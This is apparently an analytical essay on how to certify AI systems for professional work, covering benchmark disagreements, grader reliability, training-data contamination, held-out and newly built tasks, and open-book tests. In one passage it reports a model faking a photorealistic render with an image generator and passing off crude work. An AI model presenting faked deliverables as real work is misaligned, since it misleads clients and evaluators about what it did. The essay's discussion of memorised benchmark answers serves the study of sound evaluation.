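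The 5.5 points are a developer's figure about its own product, and they cannot yet be checked against the benchmarks' own pages. Scale Labs had Fable 5 at the top of its leaderboard in July, before any of these models came out. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, listed neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra on 23 November.

The conflict is only partly explained by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra being different models. IBTimes UK also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored about the same on that exam, if the settings were comparable, but Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index.

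In the Agents' Last Exam comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Under Anthropic's safeguards, another Claude model could answer when Fable 5 refused a request. Suppose that Fable 5.2 averaged 70 on its 113 tasks. Full marks on the other nine would raise its average to about 72, and zeros would cut it to about 65. So the exclusion cannot account for all of OpenAI's lead, but scoring those tasks as zeros could nearly double it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about the earlier Fable 5, found that the model's standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures. Certification tests should cover what the buyer will get, including any fallback model.

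OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable 5.2 at its maximum, so the settings probably did not favor Astra. The measure matters more, because OpenAI reported the lead on average score, which includes partial credit, and partial credit can reverse a ranking. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5, 73.1 against 71.6, but completed 52 tasks to Opus's 53. Lower on the same leaderboard, MiniMax M3.1 Flash is ten points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on average score but completed one fewer task. Partial credit helps researchers see progress on tasks that no system can finish, but a client has little use for a partly finished circuit board.

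The remaining difference probably comes from the mix of tasks. The Remote Labor Index has many visual and audio tasks, such as rendering a ring or animating an advertisement. Of the 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, 57 are in business, computing and health, and only 11 are in visual media. A model that is unusually good at 3D design would gain far more on the Remote Labor Index than on Agents' Last Exam.

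The harness can matter as much as any of this. In June 2026 Sun, Han and colleagues ran the same models in several harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4 per cent in Cursor, another company's tool. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 20.5 per cent in the open-source OpenClaw. The researchers found that, on average across well-built harnesses, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. Still, a certificate that named only GPT-5.4 would have covered both the Codex and OpenClaw systems, though one completed almost three times as many tasks as the other.

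Other benchmarks of professional work rank the models differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, of 53.9 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4 for Fable 5.2 and 41.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their 206 tasks but found it weak at software engineering. They argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam were wrong to choose domains by share of GDP or from the government's list of occupations, and they left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less. That is reasonable for following the frontier, but a certification body has to take its domains from the claim on the certificate, so a certificate covering estate agents'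 work has to be based on estate agents' tasks, however little that work is worth to an AI company.

Narrower tests may serve certification better. AA-AnalystAgent, built by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests a single skill, choosing the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports. In one task, the system must work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Requiring five correct attempts is a stricter standard than an average, and closer to what "reliably" means in a definition of competence. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, work with a single material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, which is roughly how a judge would treat it.

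Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a still narrower test using its own staff's real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result comes from one employer with unusual work, so it is weak evidence about accountancy or nursing. But a certificate for one stated use would need this kind of evidence, because the people who depend on the work set the standard. The result also makes it less important which model is ahead, since a certification body could have rejected both.

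### Do the graders agree?

Suppose two accountants each mark the same 100 sets of accounts from an AI system. Each passes 90 and rejects 10, but only three sets are rejected by both. They give the same verdict on 86 sets, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. If each had rejected ten sets at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would have passed most of the sets.

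Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job when there are more than two graders or some marks are missing.

The Remote Labor Index's grading looks less reliable after correcting for chance agreement. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a project passed. At that point no system had passed more than 2.5 per cent of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 3 per cent at random would agree about 94.2 per cent of the time. The evaluators were not guessing, since many failures were corrupt or unfinished files that anyone could spot, but the figure does not show how well they agreed on borderline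 work. Their agreement on which of two AI deliverables was closer to completion or better made is a better guide. They agreed on this 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance, which gives a corrected agreement of about 0.36. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on passes to fall as AI work improved. Scores are now in the tens of per cent, so borderline cases make up a larger share of the total.

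GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. If each comparison had only two possible outcomes, both equally likely, their agreement after correcting for chance would be about 0.42. Averaging over many graders removes much of the random disagreement from an overall win rate, but not a preference that all the graders share. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points with a prompt that mostly told the model to check its formatting. Clients care about formatting, but a certificate for tax advice should not depend on it.

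Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined how researchers who evaluate AI agents report rater agreement. Of 55 papers, 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. Caban and three AI models each coded the papers independently, and their agreement on this question was 0.83. Caban's broader claim, that about 80 per cent of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported it incompletely or left it out, is less reliable. The four coders put the share between 61 and 84 per cent, and their agreement on it was 0.55, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban sets even for exploratory work. Caban also picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so neither share is an estimate for the whole field.

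Caban proposes a minimum agreement between raters of 0.80 for any scoring used to decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with a rule, which would include certification. Caban cites mental health as a field that falls far short. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was between 0.087 and 0.295, and their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance.

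Small differences of opinion would be enough to push the coefficients towards zero if all the responses were about equally good. Caban instead sees the result as a sign that nobody had specified what the psychiatrists should be measuring, and argues that evaluators should not respond by lowering the threshold. Either way, a certification body could not tell from these ratings which responses were adequate. It might have to certify something narrower, such as whether the system notices a stated plan for suicide, after first testing that psychiatrists agree on how to rate it.

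Caban also argues that errors in designing tasks, simulating users and grading compound. A test that keeps 70, 80 and 75 per cent of its validity at these stages would keep about 42 per cent overall. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and could not supply the grading figure for any of the widely used benchmarks in the paper. Whatever the exact figures, careful grading cannot make up for a badly chosen set of tasks.

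### When an AI does the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to use models instead. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, finds that model grading is common, with one financial benchmark using a jury of three frontier models. Expert judgement remains the reference standard for open-ended work.

OpenAI trained a grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and OpenAI still recommends human grading. Caban cites another study with a wider gap, in which two people agreed with each other at 0.835 and the best AI grader agreed with them at 0.567. A panel of three models did worse, at 0.432.

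The Center for AI Safety ran the most useful test of automated grading. Its grader, built from a frontier model, opened the human and AI deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the grader's threshold until it matched human evaluators on four older models, which had passed 3.3 per cent of projects between them. On two newer models, the grader passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8 per cent, while human evaluators had passed them on 6.3 and 8.3 per cent.

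The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the grader having the same weaknesses as the systems it marks. In one project, a client wanted a bathroom redesign with a 3D model and photorealistic renders. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the render. To catch this, a grader has to open the model in the right software and look at it from several sides, which current agents do badly.

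The grader did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. But certification depends on the absolute score, and the grader's scores were off by a factor of two or three. These errors appeared on new models, after the researchers had checked the grader on old ones. A certifying body that used the grader to save money would still need people to grade a fresh random sample of every new system's work, and the correction to the grader's scores would probably change each time.

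Grading scripts like those Sun, Han and colleagues use always give the same file the same mark, but they can be consistently wrong. Caban gives the example of a script that checks an answer about the capital of France for the word "Paris" and so accepts "Paris is not the capital". Expert reviewers of Agents' Last Exam check the reference answers and tolerances to reduce such errors. Scripted grading also limits what the benchmark can include. Its designers would accept a task to reproduce an existing game exactly, but not one to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no script could judge whether the result was good. An architect's or barrister's most valuable work is often hard to grade by script for the same reason.

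### What happens before and after the deliverable

Work samples reveal kinds of failure that exams cannot. Among the AI deliverables that evaluators examined in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues traced about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and concluded that the main bottleneck was domain knowledge. The agent often improvised a script instead of using the software a specialist would use, a mistake that a multiple-choice exam gives no opportunity to make. A system that passes a set of such assignments has shown that it can combine finding information, making decisions and producing a deliverable, at least on those assignments.

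The graded tasks may cover only a small part of a domain. The graded part of GDPval covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists for GDPval's jobs. Only two of the 122 tasks in the current Agents' Last Exam are in law, and the one that Snorkel AI describes is calculating fees from a billing register. A good score on that exam would be weak support for a certificate in law.

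All three benchmarks also start with a finished brief, so, like the exams, they don't test whether a model asks for missing information. Patwardhan and colleagues tried GDPval with shorter requests, 42 per cent of the original length on average, which left out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may handle vague requests better, but this format doesn't let them ask the client questions.

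The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on clients or a team, and says that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. GDPval excludes tasks that require people to talk to each other. Evaluators could use a second model to play the client, but Caban cites evidence that this introduces errors. In a study of retail customer service with users in four countries, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The agent also did worse on hard tasks with simulated customers than with real people.

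Some benchmarks also test work over time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links assignments so that a system can use experience from one in the next, as a new employee would. The ClawMark benchmark spreads a job over several simulated days, with calendars and files changing in between. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents in companies, argues that existing work benchmarks mainly measure whether and how well the work gets done, and leave out whether a company can rely on the agent in operation.

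Even the longer tests end when the model submits its last file, so they don't cover the work that professionals do after delivery. An accountant may have to defend the figures to the tax authority two years later, and an architect has to resolve the problem when the builder finds that the stairs don't fit.

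## Tasks the model cannot have seen in training

Many professional exams and work samples are on the public internet, often with their answers, and developers train their models on much of it. A model that does well on such a task may have worked out the answer or remembered it, and its score doesn't show which. A held-out task is one that testers have kept out of the model's training data and out of anything it can consult during the test.

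### Detecting contamination

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, usually by cutting each question into runs of, say, a dozen words and looking for the same runs in the training text. This catches exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases, and it raises false alarms when a question quotes a statute that thousands of web pages also quote. An outside certification body can't run this search without the developer's data. Some test authors therefore put a canary string in their files, a random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can filter out any document containing the code, and if a model can recite it, the training data wasn't fully filtered.

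Outsiders can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. Liu and colleagues did this with Japan's medical exam and found no significant drop. If there had been a drop, the newer tasks might just have been harder. Testers can check for this with an old model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the old model scores equally well on both sets and the new model does much worse on the recent set, memory of the older tasks is the more likely explanation.

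Testers can also give a model the first words of a test item and ask it to continue. If it produces the rest word for word, including details nobody could guess, the item was in its training data. A failure to recite the item proves much less, since the model may have learned the answer without memorizing the wording.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a version of this last method on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that it had released in August 2024 and that most developers later reported scores on. The benchmark has 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The system passes if the changed code passes a set of tests hidden from it.

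In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is contamination, because the issue reports and fixes behind the tasks are public and many developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach along the way. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change to a username check when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so nobody can correct the old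 scores.

The other reason is that many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

The flawed tests also reward contamination. When a test requires a name that the bug report doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the real fix will pass, but a good programmer working only from the report will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later release of the software had added the parameter the hidden tests needed.

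About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody can solve them from the information given, a model that had never seen the fixes could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also carries the label "Flawed". A certification body could deliberately include a few questions that nobody can answer from the material supplied. A system that gets several of them right has probably seen the answers in training.

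### Keeping the tasks private

OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also uses a public set of tasks, though OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. Testers who want more protection can keep their tasks private.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the best-known example. Mathematicians wrote its 338 problems for the benchmark, and only 12 are public. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Some in Tier 4, the hardest group, take days. The system submits its answer as a short program, which a computer can check.

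The main worry is that the company being tested may have seen the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public on the day OpenAI announced o3, which had scored 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored no more than 2 per cent. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and may well have kept to that, but a certification body should not have to rely on a verbal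 promise from the company it is examining.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the holdout problems, whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

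These are GPT-5.4 Pro's scores from before June 2026. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce. But the check is weak, because with only 53 withheld problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have had to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. A holdout used for certification has to be large enough to detect a modest amount of cheating.

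By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the model solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems (97.6 per cent). If Epoch AI has withheld the same problems from OpenAI, the model missed at most one of them, so access to the other solutions can't explain the score.

A private set can still leak in other ways. Unless the developer hands over the model, every run sends the questions to the developer's own computers. A developer who sees only the total score can still learn from it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system to a private test of 50 questions, and each version would get 60 per cent of such questions right in the long run. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 73 per cent. Published work may also give away the answer to a private question. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding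 a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores date from before the corrections.

### Using tasks newer than the model

Testers can also build tasks from events that happened after the model's training ended. The benchmark ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was worried that its models had been trained on the flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a second version from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026.

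OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the original benchmark and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. On the new benchmark, Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because newer software may be better protected. Measuring memory's share would require testing an old model or a team of human experts on both sets. A buyer who had seen only the perfect score would have badly overestimated Astra's chances against a new flaw. However, during the test Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have remembered.

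A model cannot have memorized a task created after its training cutoff, provided that the developer states the cutoff correctly and has not added newer material since. But a system with web access can still look up last month's court judgment, along with a law firm's summary of it. Fresh tasks also need frequent replacement, since next year's models will have trained on this summer's tasks. And a task can be new in date only, as when an examiner takes a ten-year-old problem about a disputed will and changes the names.

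### Generating tasks from templates

A computer can easily generate millions of versions of a question by deliberately changing the names and numbers. A tester might write a template that asks what an employer owes an employee who leaves partway through the year with some unused holiday. With 1,000 possible salaries, 250 leaving dates and 20 holiday balances, the template yields 5 million questions. No model can have memorised the answers to most of them, and the tester can use a new batch for every run, which solves the problem of repeated submissions.

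A template can leak even when the individual questions are new. A developer who has seen a few of the questions can generate unlimited similar ones for practice, and its model will learn the calculation. That is fine for a certificate that covers only holiday pay, because a payroll clerk learns the calculation too. But templates work best for tasks that follow a formula, so they test judgement poorly, and a high score on 5 million variants is evidence about only one kind of task.

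### Testing on problems nobody has solved

Training data cannot contain the solution to a problem nobody has solved. Mathematics has many such problems and a strict way of checking answers. Many testers have used those of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed well over a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists which are open.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Searching a scattered literature is a useful skill, and mathematicians had overlooked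 those papers, but Weil had mistaken the retrieval of existing answers for problem-solving.

A claim that a problem is unsolved also needs checking. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two young enthusiasts posted an AI proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

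The unit distance problem, posed by Erdős in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs for a constant C. The term C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this is only slightly more than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin refined the result to show that δ can be 0.014.

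Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Roughly, the proof represents points in the plane as complex numbers and uses a set of allowed points that contains many numbers of length exactly 1. Adding any of these numbers to a point gives another point one unit away, so each one creates many unit distances. Erdős's grid uses the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced them with richer number systems of higher and higher degree. In those systems a single ordinary prime number can split into ever more factors, which combine to give a rapidly growing supply of numbers of length 1. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that there are suitable systems whose other properties do not cancel out the gain in unit distances.

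A general-purpose OpenAI model, not trained specifically for mathematics, disproved a conjecture that specialists had tried to settle for nearly 80 years. Nine outside mathematicians checked the result. This is strong evidence of skill because there was no solution to remember, and most experts believed that the conjecture was true, so what the model had read mostly supported the wrong answer.

Alon and colleagues trace the ingredients of OpenAI's proof to earlier work in number theory, and say that the idea of using number systems like these was not altogether new. The new step was letting the degree grow without limit. Most human research also combines known ideas, and a mathematician who had done the same would have got the credit. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, later came close to the same idea, arriving at the central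 structure of the proof over 15 rounds of exploration. If Gemini's training data contained nothing about OpenAI's proof, then the feat was not unique to one secret model.

A better objection concerns the failures, since OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, Bloom chose 68 important problems that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

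Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and that four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five, at a total cost of over $220,000. These September figures will soon be out of date, and they probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

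Unsolved problems also leak into training data, though slowly. Once someone publishes a solution, later models will train on it, so Epoch AI plans to drop any problem whose solution came out before a model's cutoff. People can also contribute more to an AI's solution than the announcement suggests. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced the label "human + AI" for a separate collection of about 50 unsolved problems, after several cases in which AI had been essential but people had steered it. Results a system achieved with a mathematician's help can't support a certificate for that system working alone.

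### Why a proof is weak evidence about medicine or law

Mathematical research does not require the reliability that a certificate of competence does. In the extra attempts on Bloom's list, Astra solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each. That is good enough for mathematics, because a computer can check the proofs and discard the failures, and a single correct proof settles the question. A doctor who is right only one time in three is dangerous, and nobody can check the diagnosis by computer before the patient takes the pills.

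An Erdős problem is also stated precisely and completely, so, like most exams and work samples, it doesn't test whether a system would notice that a client had left something out.

Astra's results suggest that ability in mathematics and ability in health don't rise together. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 14.6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63.4 per cent on HealthBench Professional, only 2.9 points above. The benchmarks use different scales, so the difference between Astra's two scores means little, and the health benchmark may be harder to improve on. Still, anyone who had predicted the health result from the mathematics result would have expected a bigger gain.

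Unsolved problems in medicine or law are hard to use as tests because testers cannot easily mark the answers. An open medical question may take a clinical trial of several years to settle, and good judges disagree on open legal questions. Outside mathematics and some parts of computing, testers mostly have to use questions with known answers and keep them from the model.

### A held-out test for one profession

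Suppose a certification body wants to know whether a system can prepare small companies' year-end accounts, which an accountant will review and sign. The closest precedent is again in mathematics, where First Proof, a non-profit project, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published.

The body first has to define the population of tasks that the certificate would cover. It could ask a few dozen accountancy firms for a year's job logs and sort the jobs by type of company, state of the records and what went wrong. The sample should follow these proportions, with extra cases of the rare kinds that do the most damage, such as a company about to become insolvent. Whoever works out the overall score can then weight those cases back down. Some files should lack a bank statement, so that the right response is to ask for it. If the body skips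 this stage and lets accountants write whatever comes to mind, it will get a test of interesting accounts, which are a minority.

Accountants with no tie to any developer then write the cases and the marking scheme. They can start from recent real files, changing enough that nobody can identify the company or find its filed accounts online. They should not polish their drafts with a chatbot, because that would send the test to a company whose model might take it. Someone else should run a search on each finished case to check whether it closely follows a published example, as Problem 333 did.

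Next, other accountants do the cases under normal working conditions. This pilot finds faults before the certificate is issued. A single read-through is not enough, since OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in most of the tasks they audited, even though three experts had checked each one. If competent accountants disagree about the right answer, the writers should clarify the case or drop it. The pilot also shows how often qualified people meet the standard. The body should not pilot on AI systems and drop the cases those systems solve easily, because that would bias the test against whichever system it used.

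After the pilot, the body seals the set. It fixes the pass mark and marking scheme, records everyone who has had access, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file so that anyone can later check that nobody has altered it. It also has to keep the test from leaking while the system takes it. OpenAI offers some business customers an arrangement under which it does not retain their data, and the body should require something similar in its contract. A total ban on reference material would be unrealistic, because accountants need to look things up. A frozen library of tax law and accounting standards, like the offline collection of papers in Bloom's test, would allow this without giving the system access to the open web.

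Then the developer names one version of its system and the body runs it once. First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, giving each 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers the following week. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and a harness called ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its base model, solved nine. Wrong answers received negative marks, so leaving a problem blank scored better than answering it wrongly. An accounting test should copy that rule. A developer whose system fails should have to wait for the next set of problems, since a second try at the same set would bring back the problem of the best of 20.

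Finally, the body retires the set by publishing the cases, the answers, the marks and the records of each run. First Proof did this on 14 October and will hold its next round, with new problems, in January 2027. Publication lets outsiders find errors, which is difficult when a test stays secret. But replacing the set each round takes a lot of expert time and makes results from different rounds hard to compare. Astra solved two more problems in October than the OpenAI system did in the previous round, but October's ten may have been easier. Human exam boards usually deal with this by repeating a few questions from one sitting to the next, which the body can't do if it uses each question only once. Instead, it could have the same panel of accountants from the pilot work through both sets and compare the panel's scores to see which set was harder.

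### Unseen tasks of a familiar kind

Even if a test is kept completely secret, a developer can prepare its model for the questions. It can hire accountants to write 20,000 practice cases and train the model on those. The certifying body's cases will then be new to the model, but it will have trained heavily on cases of the same kind. OpenAI says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and other developers have good reason to do the same.

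Training on cases similar to the test matters more for some certificates than for others. It matters little for preparing small-company accounts, since human trainees also learn by doing hundreds of similar files, and practice that makes a system good at the certified job is welcome. The risk is that the practice cases cover only the common jobs and the overall score hides weakness in the rest. The certifying body could check by reporting results separately for common and rare types of case. If a system gets 95 per cent of ordinary trading companies right but only 60 per cent of companies with an unusual share structure, it has probably learned a routine and may do no better when a new accounting standard changes the rules.

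If a model has practiced heavily on the kind of task being tested, its results are weak evidence for a broader claim, such as competence in accounting generally or in fields that nobody has tested. Held-out cases show that the model did not remember the answers, but not how it would cope with work unlike anything in its training, which a buyer in an untested field needs to know. To support the broader claim, testers also have to make the kind of task new, for example by using unfamiliar interactive environments such as those in ARC-AGI-3, or by building the task around a document that did not exist before the test.

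## Tests with and without supplied documents

Even if a test has not leaked, the system taking it may have access to documents that contain the answers. Companies that use AI for professional work usually supply documents with the task, such as a case file or a staff manual, and many systems can also search a larger collection. A correct answer may come directly from one of these documents. In that case, it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a question the documents don't cover. Testers can check this by asking the same questions with and without the documents.

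### Four things a correct answer can rest on

Leaving luck aside, a correct answer can rest on exactly four things:

- recall from training, when the answer was in the training data and the model reproduces it;
- retrieval from supplied documents, when the answer is on a page and the system finds and restates it;
- a rule learned from the documents, when they contain the rule but not the answer, and the system applies the rule to a case they don't mention;
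- general skill, when neither the training data nor the documents contain the answer or a rule that settles it, and the system works it out.

Suppose an insurer gives a system its new claims manual, which requires customers to report a theft within 14 days. If they go into hospital during that time, the 14 days start again on the day they leave. A system that states the 14-day limit has retrieved it from the manual. If it accepts a claim for a theft on 1 March that was reported on 27 March, because the customer left hospital on 15 March, it has applied a rule to a new case. If it explains the insurance term "subrogation", which the manual doesn't explain, it is using something from its training. If it points out that the receipt for the stolen bicycle is dated after the theft, and no document contains an instruction to compare the dates, it is using general skill.

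A tax question is harder to classify when the file contains the rule but not all the facts needed to apply it. Under an invented rule, a landlord can deduct the cost of new furniture if tenants occupied the property for at least 120 days in the year. The file contains the rule and a furniture receipt for £1,800, but no record of the tenancies. The client asks how much she can deduct. The right response is to tell her that she can deduct £1,800 if tenants were there for at least 120 days and nothing otherwise, and to ask how long they stayed.

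No document contains that response, so the system can't have retrieved it whole. It retrieved the rule and the price, applied the rule to a new case, and found that one of the conditions had no matching fact. A system that instead assumed the flat was occupied all year and answered £1,800 might be right, but only by luck. Retrieval would have been enough if the file had included a checklist telling staff to ask for the tenancy dates. So the four definitions work here only if testers apply them to each step of an answer and classify the whole answer by its most demanding step.

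### A two-by-two test

Testers usually can't see these steps, because a copied sentence and a reasoned one may look the same. They can learn more from the pattern of scores. Suppose they write 200 questions about the insurer's manual. The manual states the answers to 100 of them. The other 100 are about cases it doesn't mention, but the answers can be worked out from its rules. Each system answers every question twice in separate sessions, once without the manual and once with it. The scores below are invented.

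| System | Answer in manual: without it | Answer in manual: with it | Answer not in manual: without it | Answer not in manual: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| C | 85% | 90% | 83% | 86% |

System A gains 70 points on the questions whose answers are in the manual and 3 on the others. This indicates retrieval, since 3 points on 100 questions could easily be chance. System B gains 70 and 55 points, which indicates that it learned the rules and applied them. System C hardly needs the manual. It may be recalling similar manuals from its training data or working out what a sensible insurer would do. The table doesn't show which, but the testers could find out by changing some of the rules so that ordinary insurance practice gives the wrong answer.

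In an open-book exam made up only of questions whose answers are in the book, all three systems would have scored 90 per cent.

The hardest part of this design is writing questions whose answers follow from the manual but aren't stated in it. If a question closely resembles a worked example in the manual, a system can copy the example and change the numbers. The testers also need to control for length, since a long document might change a system's behaviour whatever it contains. They could do this by supplying an equally long manual for something else.

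### Learning a language from one book

Testers can easily confuse what a model learned in training with what it takes from supplied documents, as a 2023 experiment shows. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models several hundred pages of linguists' reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They scored the models' translations out of 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with a reference translation. The best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned Kalamang from the same material.

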